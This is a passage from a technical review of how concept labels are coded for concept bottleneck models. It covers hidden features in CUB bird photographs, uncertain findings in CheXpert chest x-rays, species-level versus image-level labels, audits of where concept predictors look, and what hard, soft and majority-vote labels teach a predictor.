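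| Coding of the hidden tail | Loss at a score of 0.8 | Learned score if the model notices the missing tail | Learned score if it recognises only the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 | 0 | 36/60 = 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 ln 0.8 − 0.5 ln 0.2 = 0.92 | 0.5 | 46/60 = 0.77 |
| Frequency in the species, 0.9 | −0.9 ln 0.8 − 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.9 | 54/60 = 0.90 |
| Masked out of the loss | 0 | No target | 36/40 = 0.90 |
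| 0, with a weight of 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.16 | 0 | 36/42 = 0.86 |
| Third value, "not visible" | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | "Not visible" | 0.90, after rescaling |

Coding the hidden tail as 0 trains the model to give "forked tail" a low score whenever the tail is cropped out of the picture, even if the bird has one. This is correct if the score means "the photograph shows a forked tail", but wrong if it describes the bird. A model that infers tail shape from the species will also score fully visible forked tails too low, because the hidden ones pull its score down to 0.60.

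Coding hidden features as 0.5 causes a smaller error for this species but introduces errors for others. If a second species never has a forked tail and the tail is hidden in a third of its 60 photographs, a model that predicts the feature from the species will give it a forked-tail score of 10/60 = 0.17 instead of 0.

Filling in the frequency gives a reasonable estimate of whether the bird has a forked tail. But when the photograph doesn't show the tail, the model learns to infer it from the rest of the image, such as the head, the wings or the background. A reader who sees a score of 0.9 for "forked tail" beside such a photograph may reasonably wonder what the model based the score on. Like "long for a sparrow", this label also depends on the category it is supposed to help predict.

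Masking leaves the photograph out of the loss for this one concept, so the model is not trained on a false label, but it also does not learn what to output when the tail is not visible. The concept predictor still produces a score for every such photograph, and the class predictor still uses it. If the model has learned to infer a forked tail from the species, that score will be near 0.9, just as if the species' frequency of forked tails had been used as the label.

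A certainty weight changes how strongly a label affects training, but leaves its target value the same. If every photograph with a hidden tail is labelled 0 and the model can tell these photographs apart from the rest, it will still learn to predict 0, only more slowly. The weight matters when the model cannot tell them apart, and even then the visible tails outweigh the hidden ones only if they appear often enough. With 54 hidden tails, each weighted 0.1, and six visible ones, all forked and weighted 1, the learned score is 6/(6 + 5.4) = 0.53.

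Adding "not visible" as a third value requires three outputs per concept. In the table, the model gives 0.56 to "forked", 0.14 to "not forked" and 0.30 to "not visible". Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives "forked" a probability of 0.56/0.70 = 0.8. When the tail is labelled "not visible", the loss depends only on the 0.30, so the label sets no target for the balance between "forked" and "not forked". This coding distinguishes hidden tails from both unforked and borderline ones. However, it gives the same label to a hidden fork that the annotator knows is there and a hidden tail they know nothing about. Separating these cases requires a second label that describes the bird.

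### How CUB records visibility

CUB has the information needed for most of these codings. According to the dataset's documentation by Wah and colleagues, one file marks each of 15 body parts in each photograph as visible (1) or not visible (0). A second file lists the workers' attribute answers. Each row contains a 0 or 1 for presence, the worker's certainty, whose lowest level is "not visible", and the response time in seconds. A researcher who loads only the presence column cannot distinguish an attribute that a worker judged absent from one that the worker could not see.

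Hidden attributes are common. Saralajew and colleagues find that detailed wing and tail attributes are especially likely to be hidden, whereas annotators can usually judge overall colour and size. Annotators marked only about 55 percent of image-concept pairs "definitely", and the remaining 45 percent or so are guesses, probable answers or parts out of view. The marks also contain errors, as in one photograph that shows only a bird's head, where the worker recorded body and tail attributes as present.

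A probability label does not show whether the annotator could see the feature. When Collins and colleagues collected the CUB-S labels, participants used the same probability bars for parts in view and parts out of view. In one published example, the question is about the colour of a back that the photograph does not show, and another example includes badly calibrated answers about the shape of a hidden wing. Someone who sets two bars to 50 for a hidden back may enter the same numbers as someone who sees the back clearly but cannot decide between two colours.

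Saralajew and colleagues weighted concept labels by certainty in their October 2026 audit of CUB. When they trained on labels for individual photographs, they multiplied each concept's loss by 0.1 for "not visible", 0.4 for "guessing", 0.75 for "probably" and 1 for "definitely". When they used labels shared by a whole species, every weight was 1. Their main ablation varies how much of the image the model can use, whether concepts share a representation and whether the species labels influence the concept scores. It does not vary the weights, so it does not measure their benefit.

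In another experiment, which bears more directly on the question, they gave classifiers the workers' concept labels, with no image, and had them name the species. A small neural network was right for 37.5 percent of the test birds when it received every label. Blanking out the labels marked "not visible" did not change this figure. Blanking out the guesses as well lowered it to 35.5 percent, and keeping only the "definitely" labels lowered it to 25.3 percent. The labels for hidden parts apparently did not help the network identify the species, while the "probably" labels helped a good deal. This is an argument for weighting doubtful labels rather than discarding them, with a weight near 0 for parts out of view. The evidence is indirect, though, because no model in this experiment had to learn the concepts from photographs.

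### Uncertain findings in chest x-rays

The best-known comparison of codings is in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a dataset of 224,316 chest x-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 observations. A program, not a radiologist, labelled the training images. It searched the summaries of existing radiology reports for mentions of each observation and classified each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. One positive mention was enough for a positive label. Without one, any uncertain mention made the label uncertain. If the report did not mention the observation, the program left the label blank.

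"Uncertain" covers at least three situations here. A radiologist who writes that a pattern "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" is unsure of the cause. "Minimal cardiac enlargement" describes a borderline heart. A radiologist who writes "heart size is stable" has compared the heart with an earlier image and is not in doubt, but a program cannot tell from that sentence whether the heart is enlarged. In none of these cases is the feature out of frame, as a tail can be. Blank labels are a separate state, but they seem to have been counted as negative. In the published counts, the positive, uncertain and negative labels add up to 187,641 for every observation, so no labels are left blank.

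Irvin and colleagues trained image classifiers with five treatments of the uncertain labels. The first four were to mask the labels out of the loss, set them all to 0 (U-Zeros), set them all to 1 (U-Ones), and make "uncertain" a third class. In the fifth, a model trained with masking predicted a probability for each uncertain label, and a second round of training used these predictions as soft labels. None of the five treatments set the uncertain labels to a fixed 0.5.

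They compared the results on 200 examinations that three radiologists had labelled from the x-rays themselves. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen x-ray with the finding scores higher than one without it. The five findings are atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), edema, and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

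| Finding | Positive labels | Uncertain labels | Masked | Set to 0 | Set to 1 | Filled in by a model | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 15.6% | 15.7% | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation | 6.8% | 12.8% | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Edema | 26.1% | 6.2% | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
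| Pleural effusion | 40.3% | 5.0% | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

For each finding, Irvin and colleagues tested whether the best treatment of uncertain labels was significantly better than the worst. It was for atelectasis, where setting them to 1 beat setting them to 0, and for cardiomegaly, where giving them a third class beat masking them. The other three differences could be due to chance, including the fairly large one for consolidation. Averaged over the five findings, the treatments scored almost the same, from 0.889 to 0.895.

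Radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually think that atelectasis is the most likely finding, so 1 is a good label for it. They also often write that a shadow may be "atelectasis versus consolidation", which gives both findings an uncertain label. The expert panel often resolved such cases as atelectasis, which would explain why 1 was the best value for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. (Irvin and colleagues write that 0 worked best for consolidation, but three other treatments score slightly higher in their own figures.) For cardiomegaly, most uncertain cases were borderline hearts. Masking them removes the hardest examples from training, whereas a third class trains the model to recognise them.

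This last case illustrates a general weakness of masking. Irvin and colleagues compare masking to deleting incomplete records in statistics, which can bias the result unless the data are missing completely at random. Borderline hearts are not a random sample of hearts, and hidden tails may not be a random sample of tails if, for example, females spend more time on the nest and have less forked tails.

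Irvin and colleagues used the same 200 examinations to select the saved versions of each model and to compare the treatments, so small differences in the results are hard to trust. The radiologists on the panel could choose "uncertain likely" or "uncertain unlikely", but Irvin and colleagues converted these answers to yes and no before taking a majority vote. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts the panel's final yes or no, but not whether it recognises doubtful cases.

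### What later work did with the uncertain labels

No treatment of uncertain labels has become standard on the basis of evidence. *More Than Positive and Negative* (2024) calls how to handle them an open problem. Its method sets them to 1 but uses a modified loss that penalises the model less for uncertain cases that are probably negative. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) compares setting them to 1 with setting them to 0 for edema, chosen partly because two automatic labelling programs disagreed more about it than about other findings. Whether an x-ray counts as uncertain therefore depends on the software as well as the radiologist. As late as August 2026, *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) sets every uncertain label to 0, citing common practice for using one fixed policy throughout. In the 2019 comparison, setting uncertain labels to 0 had the lowest score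 of the five policies for atelectasis.

A fixed policy is convenient for comparing models, but it is harder to defend when the scores are meant to serve as explanations, because a 0 can mean either "no sign of atelectasis" or "possible atelectasis".

Collins and colleagues used CheXpert in a concept-based model that predicts "No Finding" from the other 13 observations. In their simulations, they coded uncertain labels as 0.5 and unknown ones as 0. Separately, they varied the value of the original uncertain labels and found that this hardly mattered during training, partly because only 5 percent of the labels were uncertain. The value mattered more when a person supplied it to a finished model, and anything above 0 worked better than 0. Collins and colleagues explain that a value above 0 lets the model distinguish uncertain from negative. CheXpert's definition of "No Finding" probably adds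 to this effect. The label is positive only if no disease is positive or uncertain, so an x-ray whose only finding is a possible edema does not qualify. If uncertain is coded as 0, that x-ray has the same disease labels as a clear one, which does qualify. The advantage of a value above 0 may therefore come largely from this rule, and it might not carry over to a task where the answer is defined independently of the concept labels.

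*GreenRFM* (2026), a model that learns from scans and reports, sets up a broader comparison of five ways to code uncertain labels on the Merlin dataset. The first four are masking the label, setting it to 0.5, treating it as a third class, and setting it to 0 with a weight of 0.3. The fifth is ordinal and has two outputs, one for "at least uncertain" and one for "present". An absent finding has the targets (0, 0), an uncertain one (1, 0) and a present one (1, 1), so uncertain always lies between the other two. This order makes sense for a borderline heart. But the dataset uses the code −1 for both uncertain and missing labels, and a finding that nobody mentioned does not naturally belong between absent and present.

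In *CLEAR* (2025), a method for evaluating radiology reports, radiologists choose among five answers, from confidently present to confidently absent with a neutral one in the middle, and separately record whether the report mentions the condition. Recording mentions separately is useful because radiologists often leave negative findings out of their reports, so omitting a condition usually suggests it is absent, while calling it "possible" does not. *CLEAR* also notes that cautious radiologists may prefer "uncertain" even when the evidence points to a finding. For later use, it merges the five answers into positive, negative and unclear, which discards the difference between "likely" and "confidently".

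### Three-valued labels and validity flags in 2026

Some recent CBMs distinguish missing labels from negative ones. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes EA-CBM, whose concept labels can be positive, negative or unobserved. Each label has a value t and a validity flag v, both either 0 or 1. The concept loss sums v times the cross-entropy and divides by the number of valid labels, so unobserved concepts don't affect it.

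Before training this model, the software resizes each image and crops it to a square, which can remove a part, such as a tail, that the original photograph showed. If the region for a positive label is cropped away, the label becomes unobserved. In Pascal-Part, a dataset of objects with outlined parts, Yan and colleagues treat every part without an outline as negative, on the grounds that the annotators outlined all parts. A cat's leg hidden behind a sofa presumably has no outline and so counts as absent, while a leg lost in cropping counts as unobserved.

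Yan and colleagues do not test whether the flags help. Their ablations remove the losses that tie concepts to image regions, or freeze part of the network, but always keep the flags. The evaluation also uses the flags and measures concept prediction only on observed labels, so neither the training loss nor the test includes the model's scores for concepts that are out of view, although the class predictor uses those scores like any others. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model twice, once with hidden parts coded as 0 and once with them masked, and comparing the scores for hidden parts and the class predictions.

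A third value can also mean that an image was not annotated for a concept, regardless of whether the feature is visible. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) extracts concepts from a trained network and uses GPT-4.1 to label images for them. The labels are 1 for present, 0 for absent and −1 for not annotated, and the loss skips every −1. Because labelling everything would be too expensive, GPT-4.1 labels only about 1,000 images per concept, viewing them in grids of 25, and must answer present or absent for each. An image of a bird with its tail out of frame therefore receives a 1 or a 0 for a tail concept if it is in the sample, and a −1 otherwise. The experiments compare the complete method with other CBMs, so they do not isolate the effect of skipping the −1 labels.

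## Labels taken from the category instead of the image

When a bird's tail is out of frame, a researcher can label the tail by looking up the species. Most CBMs trained on CUB learn from these species-level labels for every concept in every photograph, even when the concept is visible.

### Majority voting by species

Koh and colleagues introduced these class-level labels. For each attribute, they pool the workers' answers over all photographs of a species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets a 1 for "black wing", and otherwise every crow gets a 0. They then drop the attributes that are labeled present in too few species, which leaves the 112 concepts. They keep image-level labels for the knee x-rays, so two knees with equally severe arthritis can have different concept labels.

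The vote is meant to remove noise. One untrained worker answered each question about a photograph, and CUB has about 59 photographs per species. Suppose every bird of a species has black wings and each worker independently has a 20 percent chance of answering wrongly. The chance that most of 59 workers are wrong is then less than one in a million. Voting does not remove errors that the workers share. If most of them call a rufous belly red, the species label will be "red".

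Voting also removes differences between birds of the same species. When males and females look different, or adults and young birds do, they all get the labels of whichever plumage was photographed more often. The labels also ignore pose, so a bird photographed from the front gets the same tail labels as one photographed from behind.

Whether a majority vote across a species improves the labels depends on how uniform the species is. Suppose workers mislabel a fraction e of the photographs. If the feature is present in a fraction p of all the species' photographs, the species label is wrong for a fraction p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. With e = 0.2, voting helps only if fewer than a fifth of the photographs differ from the majority. If four in ten photographs show red on the wing, voting raises the share of wrong labels from 20 to 40 percent.

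### A soft label for the whole species

A soft class-level label records the share p instead of the winner of the vote. It distinguishes a species with red wings in 45 percent of its photographs from one with red wings in 2 percent, although a vote gives both a 0. It also avoids the jump at the threshold, where 49 percent becomes 0 and 51 percent becomes 1. The soft label's average squared difference from the truth is p(1 − p). For p = 0.4 this is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the voted label and 0.20 for a single worker. The soft label beats the single worker as long as fewer than about 28 percent of the birds differ from the majority, so it modestly extends the range in which pooling helps.

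The soft label is still identical for every image of the species. One can split the variance of accurate image-level labels into two parts:

variance of the labels = variance of p between species + average of p(1 − p) within species.

A soft species label captures all the variation between species but none of the variation within a species. A male with a bright red patch and a female of the same species with none both receive 0.4. A concept predictor that reproduced these labels perfectly would score both birds 0.4, even in close-up photographs of the wing.

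### Properties that belong to a kind of animal

For some concepts, a class-level label loses no information about the individual image. A duck asleep on the grass can swim, and a better photograph would not make this clearer. An annotator asked whether the animal in a photograph "is dangerous" has to recognise the animal and recall what they know about it, so the answer is a class-level label even if the annotator labels each photograph separately.

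A model can predict such a property from visible features that tend to accompany it. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* gives "has wings" and "flight capable" as an example of often highly correlated concepts. A concept predictor that has learned to predict "flight capable" from wings will wrongly label ostriches as able to fly, though it will be right about most birds.

Tables of such properties are older than the image datasets that use them. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a psychological study in which people rated whether each of 48 animals had each of 85 features. The elephant's features include "gray" and "tusks", which a photograph can show, but also "smelly", "timid" and "smart". Researchers used the ratings to study how people reason from one category to another. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), who study this kind of reasoning, thank a colleague for his copy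 of feature data that Osherson and colleagues described in 1991. *Default Probability*, by Osherson, Stern and colleagues, is apparently the source. It concerns the probabilities that people assign when they don't know the frequencies, and was tested on undergraduates reasoning about mammals.

The Animals with Attributes datasets, which appear to descend from this work, also have 85 attributes, for 50 animal classes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, introduced the second version, which has new images and provides both a continuous table of association strengths and a binary one. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* treats the continuous values as probabilities, and it trains its attribute detectors by copying each class's binary values onto every image of that class. If the binary table marks elephants as smelly,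 every elephant photograph becomes a positive example of "smelly". The detector can only learn what smelly animals look like, and no one can check its answer against the image.

### Binary and continuous tables for unseen classes

Researchers built these tables into image classifiers mainly for zero-shot learning, in which a model must recognise classes it has no training images of. The table makes up for the missing images by describing each new class in terms of attributes that other classes share. *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* includes an early direct comparison of hard and soft category labels in this setting.

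The method computes a compatibility score θ(x)ᵀWφ(y), where θ(x) is a vector of image features, φ(y) is the row of the attribute table for class y, and W is a weight matrix. Training adjusts W so that images score higher with their own class's row than with other rows. To classify a new image, the method picks the unseen class whose row gives the highest score. The experiment used 40 animal classes for training and 10 for testing, and 150 bird species for training and 50 for testing. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over classes, for three kinds of image features.

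| Image features | Animals, binary | Animals, continuous | Birds, binary | Birds, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 36.6 | 42.3 | 15.2 | 19.0 |
| AlexNet | 45.9 | 61.9 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 52.0 | 66.7 | 37.8 | 50.1 |

Continuous values did better in all six comparisons, by 12 to 15 points with the best features. The paper illustrates why with the attribute "big". A continuous table might give rat, monkey and whale the values 2, 10 and 90, while a binary one gives them 0, 0 and 1, which makes the rat and the monkey equally big. With 85 attributes the binary rows can still differ, so the gain probably comes from more accurate distances between classes. The gain does not seem to depend on what the numbers measure, since the animal values are strengths of association and the bird values are frequencies. Its size may depend on the cut-off. The bird experiment cut the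 frequencies around their mean, whereas Koh and colleagues cut them at one half.

These results come from image features that are now more than a decade old, and later work found less difference on other measures. Xu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, trained a network on either continuous or binary species labels for CUB. The network predicted the attributes of individual photographs about equally well with both. Accuracy was 86.4 percent with continuous labels and 86.8 percent with binary ones on species it had trained on, and 85.7 and 86.7 percent on unseen species. Xu and colleagues conclude that the cheaper binary labels are good enough. But they used 0.5 as the cutoff between yes and no, which suits a network trained on binary labels. Most attributes are also absent from any one photograph. If workers usually choose one option for each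 of the 28 questions, about 28 of the 312 attributes are present, and a program that always answered "absent" would be right about 90 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues do not report how well the binary version names unseen species, where continuous values had helped.

### How often species labels and photographs disagree

In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues compared the species labels with what workers recorded for each photograph. Across the 112 concepts, the two agree on about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. Agreement rises to only about 84 percent among the pairs that workers marked "definitely", which are about 55 percent of the total.

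Agreement of 82 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from most birds. *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a similar version of the dataset has 109 features in 28 groups, and that usually only one feature per group is true of an image. This suggests that workers mark about 28/109, or 26 percent, of the concepts as present. Saralajew and colleagues report that in 64 to 65 percent of the disagreements, a worker marked a feature as present but the species label marks it as absent. These cases make up about 0.18 × 0.645 = 11.6 percent of all pairs. The opposite case, in which only the species label marks the feature as present, makes up the other 6.4 percent. The remaining cells of this table follow from these figures and the estimate of 26 percent.

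| | Species label 1 | Species label 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker marked it present | 14.1% | 11.6% | 25.7% |
| Worker marked it absent | 6.4% | 67.9% | 74.3% |
| Total | 20.5% | 79.5% | 100% |

A program that always answered "absent" would match the species labels on about 80 percent of pairs, almost as often as the workers do. Most disagreements are over features that workers marked as present despite a species label of 0, but a label of 1 is less reliable than a label of 0. Workers contradict about 31 percent of the ones (6.4/20.5) and only 15 percent of the zeros (11.6/79.5). This comparison doesn't depend much on the estimate that 20.5 percent of species labels are 1, since it holds for any share below about 36 percent. Someone looking at a photograph would probably notice most that about 45 percent (11.6/25.7) of the features workers marked as present have a species label of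 0.

Saralajew and colleagues call visibility a primary driver of this noise because agreement is lower for groups of concepts that are often out of view, such as details of the wing and tail. Those concepts may also be harder to judge when they are in view. Visibility is a weaker explanation for the direction of the disagreements. A hidden tail can explain why a worker did not mark a feature that the species has, but not why a worker marked one that the species supposedly lacks, unless the worker was guessing.

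The certainty marks support the same conclusion. If the 55 percent of pairs that workers were sure of agree at a rate of 84 percent, and the overall rate is 82 percent, the remaining pairs must agree at a rate of about 80 percent. These include every hidden part, guess and "probably" answer, yet they agree only slightly less often. About half of all disagreements concern features that a worker was sure about.

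Split votes could account for part of the surplus of features that workers saw but the species label marks as absent. Suppose 40 percent of workers call a species' belly red, 35 percent rufous and 25 percent brown. No colour has a majority, so the species gets a 0 for all three, and every photograph contributes one such feature. If 70 percent had said red, each photograph labelled "rufous" would contribute one disagreement in each direction, because the species label would mark rufous as absent and red as present. Workers who tick several colours for one part would also add to the surplus. Hidden parts can contribute indirectly if the vote counts them as absent. For example, if a tail is visible in 40 of 60 photographs and workers see a fork in 28 of those, the fork has 70 percent of the votes from photographs that show the tail but only 47 percent of all votes, so the species label marks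 it as absent.

Visibility may therefore explain why some concepts have worse labels than others, but more of the total disagreement probably comes from combining differing answers and differing birds in the vote.

### How far true concept labels go towards naming the species

Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the concepts predict the species. Given the workers' labels but not the photograph, their small neural network classified at most 37.5 percent of the test birds correctly, no matter how they treated the less certain labels. A linear model and a set of decision trees did slightly worse, so the labels probably limit accuracy more than the choice of classifier does.

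A joint CBM trained on species labels identifies 72.6 percent of the birds correctly. A concept embedding model (CEM), which passes the class predictor a vector for each concept instead of a single number, reaches 76.9 percent. When trained on workers' labels for each photograph, the two models reach 58.2 and 67.5 percent, respectively. All four figures are far above 37.5 percent, so the models seem to use more than the concepts that workers recorded.

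Some of the extra information may be legitimate. The workers' labels are noisy and binary, but a model given the photograph can learn how red a wing is and can average out individual workers' mistakes over thousands of examples. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5 percent as a reference point, not an upper limit.

This test excludes the species labels because each species has its own unique row of 112 values. A classifier given that row can look up the species, and a model that recognises the species can reproduce every concept label without examining any of the named features. Koh and colleagues report that their CBMs get 3.1 to 3.4 percent of concept labels wrong on CUB. A model that reported what workers saw in each photograph would get about 18 percent wrong by the same standard, so the lower error rate is a sign that the model is inferring concepts from the species.

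### Where concept predictors look

Researchers suspected this well before the audit. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened in both independently and jointly trained CBMs, so pressure from the species task cannot be the only cause. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this use. Other tests avoid that problem by changing the image. According to Saralajew and colleagues, an earlier study masked either the relevant part of a bird or an irrelevant one, and concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points in both cases.

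Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the image each feature could use. ResNet50, an ordinary network, can combine information from the entire image in every feature. A BagNet computes each feature from one small square patch, and the concept score is the highest value at any position. In this experiment, they trained each network only to predict the species-level concept labels, then froze it and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores.

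| Network | Patch, in pixels | Concept labels predicted correctly | Species named correctly from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so the largest patch covers about 2 percent of the picture. Limiting the network to such patches removes much of the information about species from the scores, while concept accuracy falls by only five points. This suggests that the scores of ordinary networks depend a good deal on evidence beyond the named part. But a small patch also excludes legitimate evidence, such as the outline of a wing or a pattern that extends across the back, and replacing the network changes more than the patch size, so the drop from 72 to 43 percent does not measure illegitimate information alone. Adding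 the species task to the training of BagNet-33 raised species accuracy to 55 percent and lowered concept accuracy to 70.6 percent, which is more direct evidence that the task can make scores match their named concepts less closely.

A BagNet also lets us trace every score to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues compared these patches with the marked positions of body parts in CUB, using only images where the part was visible and the model predicted the concept correctly. The next table shows how often the patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part.

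| Part that the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species labels, the model mostly used the head, even for concepts that describe the body or the wings. Every photograph of a species gets the same labels, so any patch that identifies the species predicts all of them, and the head is usually the most distinctive part. Labels for individual photographs weaken this shortcut because the belly label can change while the head looks the same. The shortcut also partly explains the high figure for head concepts under species labels, since a model that always uses the head will use the correct region for those concepts.

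Even with image-level labels, tail and leg concepts remained almost entirely in the wrong place, perhaps because those parts are small and often at the edge of the bird. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow crown, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part. It was closer in 51.9% of cases with species labels and 56.9% with image-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

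Better training can help without new labels. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a network trained on the yellow warbler, which has a yellow crown and a yellow belly, may learn the two as one feature and then fail on Scott's oriole, whose crown is black. They added a penalty that discourages the network from using the same internal features for attributes of different body parts, and another that keeps the evidence for each attribute in one compact region. Their network located 52.8 percent of body parts correctly, compared with 30.7 percent for a version without the attribute-locating component and these penalties, and 73.6 percent for a detector trained on marked part positions. Accuracy in naming unseen species rose only from 70.0 to 72.0 percent. Because locating parts improved much more than naming species did, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses the right part.

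In the audit's last test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. They tested BagNet-33 and the CEM, both trained on species labels. BagNet-33's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, compared with about 0.08 when the blur covered a random area. Most of this drop came from head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by 0.135.

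The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 when the blur covered the named part and by 0.017 when it covered a random area. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases. A person comparing the concept scores before and after would see almost no difference that could explain the new prediction. The two models' figures are not directly comparable, because the scales, networks and image preparation differ. Saralajew and colleagues ran this test only with species-level labels, so it does not show whether image-level labels would have made the scores more sensitive.

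### When the category is the right source

The best argument for class-level labels is that they contain less random error. The workers sometimes guessed, used "red" and "rufous" inconsistently, or described parts that were out of view, and a model trained on their labels learns to reproduce these errors. When a concept hardly varies within a species, as with bill shape in many birds, the species label probably also describes the individual photograph better than a worker's label does. Species labels are also an advantage if the aim is to name the species, since the CBM was 72.6 percent accurate with them and 58.2 percent accurate without them. However, the audit suggests that much of this gain comes from recognising the species by other means.

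Like voting, training on many photographs reduces some of the noise. The CBM and CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on workers' labels matched the species labels on 84 percent of pairs, slightly more often than the workers' labels did. They matched the workers' labels on only 80 percent. The models apparently learned what is typical and ignored some individual mistakes, though they may also have ignored some real differences between birds.

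A researcher can also combine the two sources with Bayes' rule. If 40 percent of a species have red on the wing and a worker is wrong 20 percent of the time, a "yes" from the worker makes the probability of red

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73,

and a "no" makes it 0.14. If 98 percent of the species have the feature, a "no" lowers the probability only to 0.92. The result is a soft image-level label that overrules an isolated mistake in a uniform species but still separates males from females in a varied one. It requires an estimate of the workers' error rate, which CUB cannot easily supply because only one worker answered each question. It also still depends on knowing the species, so it can be used to make training labels but not to describe a bird that nobody has identified.

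Sometimes the user wants the fact about the category. A hiker who photographs a snake needs to know whether that kind of snake is venomous, and a label restricted to what the picture shows would not answer that. If the model can identify the species, looking up the answer in a table is more reliable than predicting "venomous" as though it were a visible feature. A concept predictor is more useful when the species is missing from the table. For example, it may correctly infer from an unfamiliar bird's webbed feet that the bird can swim. The score is then a prediction about the kind of animal, based on features that someone can check in the photograph.

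## What a concept predictor learns from hard and soft labels

Training pushes a concept predictor towards the scores that minimize its loss. Those scores depend on how the labels were made, even when the same people looked at the same pictures. For example, a large set of photographs might show reddish wings so alike that the model must give them all the same score. For each photograph, 70 percent of people would answer yes to "Is the wing red?"

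Binary cross-entropy, the loss introduced earlier for yes-or-no concepts, compares a score p with a label t. A network computes p by mapping an unrestricted number, the logit, to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − t. If every photograph has the annotator share of 0.7 as its label, the slope is p − 0.7, so the score stops changing at 0.7, where the slope is zero. If the labels differ between photographs, the average slope is p minus the average label, so the score settles at that average.

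Now suppose that one randomly chosen person labels each photograph. Seven in ten photographs get a 1 and three in ten get a 0, so the average slope is

0.7(p − 1) + 0.3p = p − 0.7.

A predictor trained on single votes learns the same score as one trained on the share of annotators who voted 1, but its training is noisier. Suppose that share is 0.7 and the predictor's score is already 0.7. Each photograph labelled 1 then pushes the score up with a strength of 0.3, and each photograph labelled 0 pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. These pushes cancel on average, but they have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance falls to 0.21/5 = 0.042 if each label is the average of five votes, and to zero if every label is exactly 0.7.

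Differences between annotators' votes cancel out only if the model gives similar photographs similar scores. When each photograph has a hard label from one annotator, a network large enough to memorise its training set can reduce the loss further by reproducing each annotator's vote. A network that memorises a soft label of 0.7 still outputs 0.7.

### What a majority vote teaches

If five people label each photograph and the majority decides, the label is 1 whenever at least three of them say yes. The probability of this is

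10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84.

The model then learns a score of 0.84, although only 70 percent of people would say yes. Larger panels move the score further from 0.70.

| People who would say yes | Score learned from single or averaged votes | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1 |
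| 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 |

Adding annotators makes the average of their votes more precise, but it makes the majority label less informative about how much they disagree. The theory in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) likewise predicts that a classifier trained on separate votes will be calibrated, while one trained on majority votes will become less calibrated as the number of labels per item grows.

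Whether 0.84 is a distortion depends on what the 70 percent represents. *Crowd Labeling* (2013), a survey of ways to combine answers from many people, uses the same kind of calculation to explain the benefit of voting. It assumes that each item has one true answer, which each person gives with a fixed probability. If the wing is red and 30 percent of the answers are mistakes, a majority vote among five people raises the proportion of correct labels from 70 to 84 percent, and the ideal score is 1. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) finds such improvements for artificially corrupted image labels, especially when there are many labellers and few errors. But if the other three people in ten use the word "red" more narrowly, the vote removes that difference from the labels.

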